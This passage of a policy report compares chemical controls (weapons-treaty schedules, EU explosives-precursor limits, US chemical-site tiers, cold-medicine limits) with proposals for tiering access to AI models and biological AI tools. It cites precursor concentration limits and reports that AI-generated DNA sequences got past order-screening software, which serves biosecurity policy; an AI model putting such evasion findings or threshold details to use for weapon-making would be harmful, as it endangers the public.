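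Schedules 2 and 3 have no ceiling. Countries declare sites that handle more than a certain amount each year, and inspectors can visit the larger ones. The figures below come from the Schedule 1 rules and from two other pages on the same website, *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*.

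| Control | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | 1 tonne in total | None | None |
| Site activities that count towards the thresholds | Production | Production, processing and consumption | Production |
| Countries declare a site above | 100 g a year for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year |
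| Inspectors can visit above | The same amounts | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Longest routine inspection | Varies by facility | 96 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it | 24 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it |
| Trade with non-members | Banned | Banned | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

These thresholds are still in force. The UK government (2025) uses the same Schedule 2 thresholds in its instructions to companies, and its *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) uses the same ones for the 17 chemicals on Schedule 3.

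Inspection rules also differ between Schedules 2 and 3. Inspectors decide how often to return to a Schedule 2 site based partly on how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores and how easily its owners could convert it to make toxic chemicals. The OPCW picks Schedule 3 sites at random, with some weighting for geography and for what it knows about each site. It must give at least 120 hours' notice of a Schedule 3 inspection, compared with 48 hours for Schedule 2.

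The annual limit on these random inspections is three plus 5% of a country's declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 sites therefore gets at most 8 visits a year, while one with 1,000 sites gets at most 20, or one for every 50 sites.

The convention also covers some factories that make nothing on the schedules. The treaty text published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals (carbon compounds), with a lower threshold of 30 tonnes for certain types. According to British guidance, these plants matter because they are versatile, and their owners could switch them to making something more dangerous. The treaty therefore subjects them to inspection for what they could make as well as what they do make. Evaluators who judge an AI model by its extractable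 capability use similar reasoning.

### Why large-scale production brings lighter controls

One reason to put a widely used chemical in a lighter tier is that strict controls would harm the industries that depend on it. If phosgene were in Schedule 1, no country could hold more than a tonne of it, and factories that use it to make plastics would have to close.

The difference also partly reflects how dangerous the chemicals are. Schedule 3 chemicals are generally much less toxic than nerve agents, so an army needs far more of them. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, dates the start of modern chemical warfare to 22 April 1915, when German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. If armies need amounts like that, a 30-tonne threshold is less lax than it looks.

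But the inspection rules suggest that the difficulty of policing matters more. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors must verify that nobody has diverted the chemical to a forbidden purpose. At a Schedule 3 site, they do not have to verify this, but they check that the site's activities match its declaration and, in particular, that nobody there is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals.

The declaration is also too vague to reveal most diversions. Countries report a site's Schedule 3 production in broad ranges, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. A company making 50,000 tonnes a year could lose thousands of tonnes without making its declaration false. More precise reporting would help, but small measurement errors at a plant that size could still hide several tonnes.

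The lighter tier mainly reflects what controls would cost and what inspectors can police, with danger playing a smaller part. When a company finds a new commercial use for a chemical, the chemical stays just as toxic and more people can get hold of it, yet the guidelines count large-scale production in favour of a lighter schedule. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, treat wide access to open-weight AI models as grounds for more caution. Both positions make sense if danger and enforceability are separate questions. A model that millions of people have downloaded may deserve a high hazard rating even though strict controls on it would achieve little.

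### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. According to The Trench, a specialist website, the criterion prohibits purposes instead of chemicals so that the ban also covers substances nobody has invented yet.

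This approach makes intent decisive. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that police may use tear gas against a riot, but an army that uses the same gas as a method of warfare is using a chemical weapon. Investigators cannot observe intent directly, but they can check whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit a permitted purpose. A waterworks obviously needs enough chlorine to treat a town's water, but an air base with no water to treat has no such reason to hold hundreds of cylinders of it.

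Chlorine is on none of the schedules, although it seems to meet the guidelines for Schedule 3, because armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in very large quantities. Its absence suggests that negotiators weigh the guidelines rather than apply them automatically. The rules for versatile organic chemical plants don't cover chlorine production either, because chlorine contains no carbon.

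The general purpose criterion still applies to chlorine. Investigators for the OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The gas injured 35 people whom the investigators identified by name and affected dozens more. Syria had joined the treaty in 2013, so this use was illegal even though chlorine was unscheduled. Putting chlorine in Schedule 3 would probably not have prevented the attack, because inspectors who look for production above 200 tonnes a year are unlikely to notice one missing cylinder.

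The criterion's weakness is that intent is hard to prove, and the proof often comes late. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and published their conclusions more than nine years after the attack. They gained full access to Syria only after its government fell in December 2024. They had no authority to convict anyone or make a final finding that Syria had broken the treaty.

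Member states also have to act before an attack. The treaty requires them to make its prohibitions part of their criminal law, so prosecutors can charge a person who prepares a chemical weapon from unscheduled ingredients. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* names chlorine as an unscheduled chemical of security concern and describes measures governments can take, such as export controls and reporting requirements. Some governments also limit what the public can buy.

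### The 2019 amendment

The schedules did not change for more than 20 years after the treaty took effect. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, which was on none of the schedules. Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. On 30 June, two people in nearby Amesbury fell ill after finding a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, and Russia denied the accusation.

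Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), they kept these agents out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and publicising a new kind of weapon. Inspectors can use a public list of dangerous things to learn what to look for, but weapon-makers can use it the same way.

The attacks made this secrecy harder to justify. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces the diplomacy that followed. Kelle worked at the OPCW during most of it. The main steps were these:

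- On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the date that OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records.
- On 30 November, Russia made its own proposal in five parts. It included carbamates, a separate group of nerve agents that the United States had studied but never made into weapons.
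- In January 2019, the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, backed the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal. In February it rejected Russia's, largely because OPCW staff had found that one part did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1.
- In April, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the annual meeting of all member states.
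- In September, Russia dropped the disputed part.
- On 27 November, the member states adopted both proposals by consensus.

The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW notified governments (OPCW, 2020). They were adopted more than 13 months after the first formal proposal and took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. That is a respectable pace for a treaty whose members were also in a bitter dispute over Syria, but it would be too slow for AI models.

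Novichok attacks were already illegal under the general purpose criterion. The amendment extended the Schedule 1 ceiling, declarations and inspections to the new entries. Costanzi and Koblentz note that countries did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. They also recommended broader entries, since one of the additions covered a single Novichok but not its close relatives.

Kelle sees this as a limit of any list that tries to put a general ban into practice. American drug officials faced much the same problem with variants of fentanyl. In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled several of the new entries but was still not on any schedule.

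## Limits on chemicals the public can buy

The Chemical Weapons Convention measures most chemicals in kilograms or tonnes, which is appropriate for the amounts that factories and armies handle. Someone making a bomb or a batch of methamphetamine at home may need only as much as a shopper can carry. Governments in Europe and the United States therefore also control smaller amounts, with limits that depend on the product's strength, the quantity and the buyer.

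### Explosives precursors in the European Union

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is the European Union's main law limiting which chemicals the public can buy. It covers explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives, and divides them into a restricted list and a reportable list. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use restricted chemicals above a set concentration. They can buy reportable chemicals, such as acetone and several nitrates, at any concentration. Sellers must report suspicious purchases from either list.

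The regulation's first annex contains the limits for restricted chemicals, as percentages by weight:

| Chemical | Anyone can buy up to | With a licence, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Nitric acid | 3% | 10% |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 12% | 35% |
| Sulphuric acid | 15% | 40% |
| Nitromethane | 16% | 100% |
| Ammonium nitrate | 16% nitrogen | No licence available |
| Two chlorates and two perchlorates | 40% | No licence available |

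Each member state decides whether to offer licences, so a purchase that is legal with a licence in one country may be illegal in another. Officials must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product or a substitute would do, how the applicant would store it, and any criminal record. A licence lasts at most three years.

European legislators set the upper limits by weighing danger against benefit. According to the regulation's preamble, above those concentrations the risk of someone making explosives outweighs the public's negligible legitimate use, because weaker products or alternatives work as well. The legislators also ended licensing for chlorates and perchlorates because, according to the preamble, the public has no legitimate use for them above the limit. American drug law applies a similar test of medical use, but only once for the whole country. The European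 legislators considered what the public in particular would lose, so they could bar the public from buying a product and leave it available to industry.

### Hydrogen peroxide at three strengths

Hydrogen peroxide is a common bleach and disinfectant. Under the regulation, anyone can buy a 9% solution without showing identification. A member of the public needs a licence to buy a 20% solution, and at every sale the shop must check the licence and the buyer's identity, then write the amount sold on the licence.

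No licence allows a member of the public to buy a 50% solution. A paper mill can buy it as a professional user if it can show a need connected with its business. The seller must ask for identification, details of the business and the intended use, judge whether that use fits the trade, and keep the information for 18 months. For a regular customer, the seller needs to do this only once a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. An industrial chemist who wants the same solution for a hobby counts as a member of the public, because the legal category depends on the purpose of the purchase, not the buyer's expertise.

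The regulation doesn't cap volume, so a person could legally buy a hundred bottles of the 9% solution, though the seller may have to report such a large order. Shops and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours of judging it suspicious, even if they refuse the sale. Warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity or combination, won't show identification or insists on paying with a lot of cash. Businesses must also report significant thefts and losses within 24 hours.

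This duty applies to both weak and strong peroxide, except for traces in complex mixtures. The lightest control therefore applies most widely. It relies on the judgement of shop staff, and sellers must teach them the rules. It places almost no burden on honest customers.

The rules may soon change. In July 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for evidence on a revision, and it held a consultation from March to June 2025. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, the revision might extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals that people could misuse in attacks. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the Commission said it was still reviewing the regulation and noted that bomb-making manuals were circulating online.

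### Four tiers for American chemical sites

The United States instead graded the places that held dangerous chemicals, under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the programme in its later years.

The programme's list included more than 300 chemicals, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Most had a screening threshold quantity, the amount at which a site had to report its holdings to the government. Some had more than one, depending on the risk. The threshold for chlorine was 2,500 pounds for the risk of a toxic cloud released at the site, but 500 pounds for the risk of theft, because a thief needs much less than it takes to endanger a neighbourhood. Sites had to report hydrogen peroxide only if they held at least 400 pounds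 at a concentration of 35% or more.

When a site crossed a threshold, officials got the information to decide whether it was high-risk and, if so, to place it in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. They based this decision mainly on the quantities and concentrations of chemicals the site held, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Security* (2026). In 2023, about 45,000 American sites had hazardous chemicals, and CISA had designated about 3,200 of them, or 7%, as high-risk. These sites had to write a security plan covering 18 standards, such as fencing, access control and background checks, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Sites in more dangerous tiers had to meet the standards more strictly.

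It makes sense to use a simple numerical threshold to decide which sites to examine, and a closer assessment to decide each site's tier. A threshold alone would not have distinguished a remote warehouse from a plant beside a school. Assessing all 45,000 sites in depth would have taken far more inspectors.

The programme ended on 28 July 2023, when its legal authority expired. Axios (2023) reported that the House of Representatives had voted 409–1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year extension before the Senate left for the summer. CISA then announced in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it could no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals or follow their security plans.

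Congress had not revived CFATS by September 2026, when GAO published its audit. Site owners now decide how much security they need. CISA still offers voluntary help, but it has cut most on-site assessments, and its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. Its officials told GAO that they no longer have a way to collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites. The tiers depended on mandatory reporting, so CISA can't assign tiers to new sites, and the old ratings go out of date.

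It is hard to say how much safety the country lost, because CISA has not assessed the effects. The programme had checked about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches. The checks cost the agency about $500,000 a year, which is cheap if even one of the 13 meant harm. A match doesn't establish that, however, and the count leaves out anyone who never applied because of the checks. GAO recommended offering the checks again on a voluntary basis, but the department disagreed.

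### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Under American drug law, the DEA keeps two lists of chemicals used to make illegal drugs. List I consists mainly of precursors that become part of the drug, such as pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can convert into methamphetamine. List II consists mainly of solvents and other chemicals used in production, such as acetone and sulphuric acid, which have many more industrial uses. Firms that distribute List I chemicals generally have to register with the DEA, while the rules for List II mostly concern records and reports of larger transactions.

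Since 2006, federal law has limited each person to buying 3.6 grams of the cold medicine pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Shops must store it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check buyers' identification and keep a logbook of sales. Nine grams is enough for the usual maximum adult dose every day of the month, so the limit hardly affects someone with a cold.

Legislators adopted this rule after illegal drug makers had found ways around several earlier ones. According to Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg's *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013), a 1988 law regulated bulk powder but not tablets, and laws in 1996 and 2000 restricted larger sales of tablets but exempted blister packs. Each time, producers switched to whatever remained unregulated, and by the early 2000s many were buying ordinary cold medicine.

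Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted over-the-counter sales of medicines used to make methamphetamine. Because the restrictions began on different dates, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had already acted with states that had not, allowing for each state's existing trend. They estimate that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Domestic production fell by less, about 25%, because small laboratories closed most often.

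They found no rise in the price of methamphetamine after adjusting for purity, and no significant fall in use. Users apparently switched to methamphetamine made elsewhere, which fits the DEA's evidence that imports from Mexico grew at about the same time. The measures of use are indirect, because they come from workplace and hospital drug tests that can't distinguish methamphetamine from other amphetamines. But the data on price, drug tests and arrests were consistent with each other. Closing the laboratories was still worthwhile, because their toxic waste harms people who don't use the drug.

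Precursor controls have sometimes done more. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 effective. The 1988 law that did not cover tablets also required wholesalers of other drug-making chemicals to keep records. After it took effect, the price of heroin rose by 93% and its purity fell by 40%, and the disruption lasted two to five years. The interventions that failed generally targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small operations, or stopped working when suppliers found new sources.

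Their figures suggest that controls work better further up the supply chain. Five of the ten wholesale measures were effective, compared with seven of the 25 retail ones. Police also closed two companies that were diverting chemicals, and both closures were effective. The numbers are small, and most come from the American methamphetamine market. One plausible explanation is that making pseudoephedrine takes a large industrial plant, so officials have only a few manufacturers to watch, while a retail limit has to work at every pharmacy. Groups of buyers can also get around a retail limit by each buying a legal amount.

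The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two European Parliament committees backed a draft in November that would tighten the EU's drug precursor rules. Suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals would have to register above certain quantities, and online marketplaces would have to check a seller's authorisation before a listing appears. The draft would also ban "designer precursors", which chemists develop to get around the existing lists, much as they did with fentanyl variants.

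### What could stand in for quantity in AI

Under all these rules, one substance can fall into several classes. Peroxide moves from open sale to licensed sale as it gets stronger, and a site came under CFATS if it held enough chlorine. A mill can legally buy a 50% solution that a hobbyist cannot. A law on AI models could copy this method only if it had something to count, and the main candidates are computing power, queries and users.

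The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and a regulator could ask for the figure before release. However, it is the same for every copy of the model, so it resembles a chemical's concentration more than its quantity. It is also only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods get more capability from the same computing power, and a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. A computing threshold set in 2019 would therefore need constant revision, whereas a 35% peroxide solution is as dangerous today as it was then. Training computing power would work best as a screening threshold, like those CFATS used, to identify models that need a closer look.

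The computing power people use to run a model is roughly comparable to the quantity of a chemical they buy. Someone with more machines can run more copies for longer, which matters for a large cyberattack. Companies that rent out machines already measure use for billing, so they could check large customers and report suspicious ones. These checks would cover people running large open-weight models on rented hardware, whose use the model's developer can't monitor. They would miss people who run small models on personal computers or who own enough machines to run large ones.

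Queries, the requests a user sends to a model, are the closest match for grams of pseudoephedrine. The provider of a guarded model can count each account's queries and set a daily limit, though a determined user could open several accounts, just as methamphetamine makers send several people to the pharmacy. A bigger problem is that harm doesn't rise steadily with the number of queries. One correct answer to a dangerous question may be enough to cause harm, and the user can save and share it, while a software company might send a million harmless queries in a week. A query limit therefore works much better against misuse that takes sustained work, such as probing many computer systems for flaws, than against misuse that depends on a single piece of information. It can't apply to downloaded weights, because only the user sees the queries.

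The number of users is the least suitable measure of quantity for an AI model. It is already part of accessibility, so also using it to measure danger would count it twice. A single capable user can also do serious damage. A provider knows the number only after launch, and for an open-weight model, downloads are a poor guide to it, since one person may download a model and never run it while another uses one copy to serve thousands of people.

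Rules about the buyer transfer more easily to AI models than rules about quantity. A provider can ask who a customer is and what the model is for, as a seller of strong peroxide must. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview to chosen security teams was a licence of this sort. A provider can also watch for requests that don't fit the customer's stated business and report them. To work as the European system does, these reports would have to go to a shared contact point, so that someone one provider turned away could not start again with another.

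## The Global Risk Index for AI biological tools

Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, such as genomes or protein structures, to predict how living things behave or to design new molecules. A vaccine developer can use one to anticipate how a virus will change, and an attacker could misuse the same prediction. In September 2025, RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. It rates tools on what someone could do by misusing them and on how easily people can get them. The index is a non-binding guide to which tools deserve attention first, since neither organisation has regulatory power.

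### How the researchers chose 57 tools

The researchers first divided AI biological tools into eight categories, as Zakaria of RAND Europe explained in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026). Four cover the design of viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), proteins, small molecules and genomes. Three cover pathogens' properties, their interactions with the organisms they infect, and the immune system, including vaccines. The last covers tools that plan, simulate and automate experiments.

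A search of the scientific literature found 890 tools. Experts suggested another 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The researchers judged that 367 of these might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, and picked 57 for full assessment to get a small set that still covered different tasks, types of model and routes to misuse.

The 57 tools are therefore not a random sample, and the results provide little information about ordinary biological software. Some dangerous tools may also be missing, because 310 of the shortlisted tools never got a full assessment.

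Developers in 76 countries made the 1,131 tools, and even the 57 finalists came from 24 countries, so no single government could control many of them. A government could not rely on chip controls either, because many biological tools need only modest computing power to train.

### Two scores and three outcomes

Each finalist received one score for its misuse-relevant capabilities, which is close to potency, and another for its maturity and availability. Combining accessibility with maturity makes some sense, since a half-finished program with public code may be harder to use than a polished one behind a login. CLTR lists capabilities, accessibility and technological maturity as three separate elements in its entry in Tessa and Anemone's newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (2025).

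The researchers then combined the two scores into one rating. The table uses Zakaria's percentages and the counts in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Zakaria calls the result a composite score, and RAND's project page gives the colours but not the points on each scale or the rule for combining them. That rule could easily change the order of the tools. For example, using invented scores from 1 to 4, a closed tool might get 4 for capability and 1 for availability, while an open one gets 2 and 4. The open tool ranks first if the scores are added, by 6 to 5, or multiplied, by 8 to 4. If each tool is ranked by its higher score, they tie. If capability counts first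 and availability only breaks ties, the closed tool ranks first.

Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the Red tools were fully open source, which is eight of the 13. Anyone can therefore already download most of the tools that worried the researchers most. But the figure doesn't show that developers are especially likely to publish their most dangerous work, because availability is part of the rating. An open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one.

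Bengio and colleagues also cite a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. Whether safeguards are on or off matters a great deal when evaluators measure a language model's potency, but most biological tools have none to turn off. The only protection for those tools is a limit on who can use them, such as Google DeepMind's decision to give its protein-design system AlphaProteo only to selected researchers.

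### What a Red rating means for a government

A Red rating recommends that governments examine a biological tool more closely, but it has no legal effect. By contrast, when American officials put a drug in Schedule II, the law imposes prescription rules, production quotas and storage requirements. Zakaria lists the next steps: testing the priority tools urgently and in depth, including with red-teaming (having experts try to misuse a tool to find its dangers), funding technical safeguards and oversight, repeating the assessment periodically, and coordinating with other countries.

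This resembles the first stage of the American chemical site programme, which used a simple screen to decide which sites needed a full assessment. The chemical programme could then order a site to improve its security, but a government that confirms one of the eight open Red tools is dangerous cannot recall it. The government can still ask the developer not to publish the next version, or strengthen checks at the later stage when someone tries to turn a design into physical material.

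Most existing rules apply at those later checks. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, reviewed 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidelines that might cover protein engineering, the category in which the index recommended action on the most tools. They found no enforceable duty that begins when an AI model produces a design. The closest American rules concern companies that make synthetic DNA to order and the customers who buy it. The team did this work at a weekend hackathon and had no lawyers check it, so it may have missed something, but the gap it describes is plausible. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found AI-generated sequences that could get past the software used to screen DNA orders, which led to work on better detection.

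RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) has since proposed an "if-then" framework that identifies thresholds for hazardous capabilities and matches them with policy responses. This could bring the index closer to a real schedule, in which officials agree on the controls for a tier before they know which tools will belong in it.

### Unnamed tools, missing benefits and old ratings

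The index does not name the 57 tools in its final selection. Manlangit and colleagues read this as a deliberate precaution, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people find ones to misuse. Western governments kept Novichok nerve agents out of the chemical weapons negotiations for a similar reason.

The index publishes its results by category and withholds the names of the tools, which makes it hard to use and to check. A university cannot tell whether its software is rated Red, a website that hosts models cannot decide what to remove, and an outside biologist cannot dispute a rating. Manlangit and colleagues had to build a substitute list from a database of 361 protein engineering models. They could assign only 103 of them to a country, and the database left out some influential tools. Withholding the names is a reasonable compromise for the public, but the developers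 and governments expected to act need them.

The score does not account for a tool's benefits. Some Red tools can predict which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity, which is also useful for designing vaccines. Two tools with the same rating could therefore deserve different treatment if one is central to vaccine work and the other has a safer substitute. Zakaria suggests adding cost–benefit analysis to future assessments. Until someone does that analysis, a Red rating is a good reason to investigate a tool, but not to ban it.

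It is also uncertain how much real danger a high score represents. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research, found much of it speculative or weak in its methods, and concluded that the biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Several of them worked for Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in light regulation, but many others came from universities and other institutions, and their criticism of the evidence was fair. Since then, researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and made working viruses from them. That result weakens the claim that the danger is merely speculative, but it doesn't show that someone without a skilled team and a laboratory could do the same, or that the method would work for a virus that infects people.

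The ratings also go out of date. More than half of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and the index is now 15 months old. If the pace has held, many of today's leading tools have no rating. A rating can also become wrong when the tool stays the same but other software changes around it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes its own tiers based on capability, accessibility and consequences, and says that a capability's tier depends on context rather than being fixed.

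### The Risk Index Observatory

RAND accepts that existing assessments are "mostly static and descriptive", and is building the Risk Index Observatory (RIO) to replace the single report with continuous monitoring. Automated web searches will eventually look for new tools. A specialised language model will make a first estimate of their risk from their technical descriptions, and experts will review the tools that seem most important.

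The Observatory will publish summaries on an open website and reserve detailed ratings for trusted government users. This should partly solve the secrecy problem, because officials can see more than the public, but outside scientists will still have trouble checking the ratings.

Automated reading should make it easier to keep up with new tools, but a technical description covers what a developer built and chose to report. It may include little information about extractable capability, such as what the tool could do after further training on dangerous data. A quick first estimate could therefore miss a dangerous tool whose description seems harmless.

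RAND also plans a calculator for AI developers. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and get an estimate of its risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. The calculator may prove the more useful half of the project, because a developer who uses it before publishing a model can still choose a safer way to release it.

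### Severity and skill

In February 2026, RAND published a different scoring method, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. It covers only the use of AI to modify certain capabilities of viruses, and it pairs the severity of a biological change with the skill an actor would need to make it. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites both the RAND method and the index.

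The skill a tool requires is a better measure than its availability of who can use it to do harm. For example, anyone might be able to download both a tool that helps a few dozen expert virologists make a very harmful change and one that helps thousands of biology graduates make a less harmful one, but far more people could misuse the second. The distinction matters because, as Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, some biological tools may advance the scientific frontier without making misuse easier for beginners.

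However, a score based on severity and skill omits whether people can get the tool. Even an expert cannot misuse a model that its developer never releases. The required skill can also fall over time, particularly if general AI agents learn to operate biological tools for their users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines this possibility.

### From a risk level to a form of access

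The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, then addressed who should be allowed to use a risky tool. Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed developers, funders and other experts before drawing up NTI's scheme, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. A developer first assigns the tool to one of four risk levels, then chooses how to provide it. The risk level and how the tool is provided together determine which users to admit.

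Carter and Butchello base a model's level mainly on its misuse-relevant capabilities, using the index's detailed rubric as a starting point. The level can rise if the model is trained or validated on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything previously documented, or can work across many kinds of organism. A model that predicts whether proteins will interact is at level 1, while one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data is at level 4.

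A developer can give users the full model (its code, training data and weights) or provide access through an application programming interface (API). With an API, users send requests to a model on the developer's machines and get back only the results.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
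| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The checks become more demanding with each type of user. An identifiable, legitimate user confirms an email address or phone number and shows a connection to a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, the developer might also hold a video call or inspect government identification, and look for publications or other signs of belonging to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer examines the plans and might ask for grant documents or speak to a colleague. Sellers of strong hydrogen peroxide in Europe ask a simpler version of the same question when they ask a business what it wants the chemical for.

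The NTI levels are used to decide who gets access to a tool, whereas the index counts existing access as part of its score. If the developer of a Red tool took it off the internet before anyone had copied it, its availability score would fall and it might become Amber. Its NTI level would stay the same, because that level doesn't depend on who can reach the tool. The NTI levels are therefore a safer basis for rules, because they avoid the circular reasoning of justifying lighter controls on a tool by its limited access.

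From level 2 upwards in the table, a developer may give API access to the same users who could have the full model of a tool one level lower. Withholding the weights therefore offsets one level of danger. Tse and colleagues did not say how large the allowance for guarded models should be. The table fills that gap, at least for biological tools.

One level may be too generous at the top of the scale, because capping queries and monitoring for unusual volumes of requests do little if a single design is enough to do harm. Carter and Butchello concede that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. Their framework also has no red line, meaning an outcome treated as unacceptable whatever the benefit. Even at level 4, someone with a suitable project can receive the full model.

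At levels 3 and 4, a licence should forbid approved users to share the model's weights. But a licence can't stop someone from breaking it, and a single leaked copy would defeat its purpose. A better option, which Carter and Butchello also suggest, is to let approved users work with the weights on protected machines that prevent copying.

### How a supervised service can widen access

Carter and Butchello argue that restricting a model's weights and offering it through an API can make it usable by more scientists than releasing the weights would. A biologist at a small hospital may lack both the computers to run a downloaded model and the expertise to install it. With an API, the host supplies the machines and can provide a simple interface.

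At level 2, the API is open to everyone, but only people who pass a check can get the full model. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

The argument is strongest for scientists who only want results. Others need to examine a model, reproduce a published finding or adapt the code to a new problem, and some of that work is impossible without the weights. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept these needs as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. Some APIs let users fine-tune a model with their own data, though the host must then watch for training that makes the model more dangerous.

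The checks could shut out the people the API is meant to help, because standards of legitimacy tend to favour established institutions. A researcher at a new laboratory in a poorer country may struggle to prove that the work is genuine. Several of the experts interviewed for the framework wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to judge the evidence instead of an automatic system. This approach is fairer but costs more. A university group may be unable to keep even a basic registration system running for long if the doctoral student who wrote its software has left. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms where needed.

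Developers also have to consider what they publish besides the weights. If the code and training data are public, a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. The cost of training is a serious obstacle for large language models but a much smaller one for the many biological tools that need only modest resources, so developers of those tools may have to restrict the training data too.

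## Release tiers from DeepSeek, Z.AI and Concordia AI

Two Chinese developers of open-weight language models set out release rules in 2026. Z.AI wrote a framework with Concordia AI in November, and DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December. Z.AI and Concordia AI start from unacceptable outcomes and assess how close a model comes to them. DeepSeek starts by comparing the model with other models, so its tiers can shift whenever a competitor releases a stronger one.

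### Four dimensions of a danger threshold

Tse and colleagues wrote the November framework as a companion to a more general one, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. They adopted its red lines, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. They also adopted its "yellow lines", which are early signs that a developer should increase its precautions.

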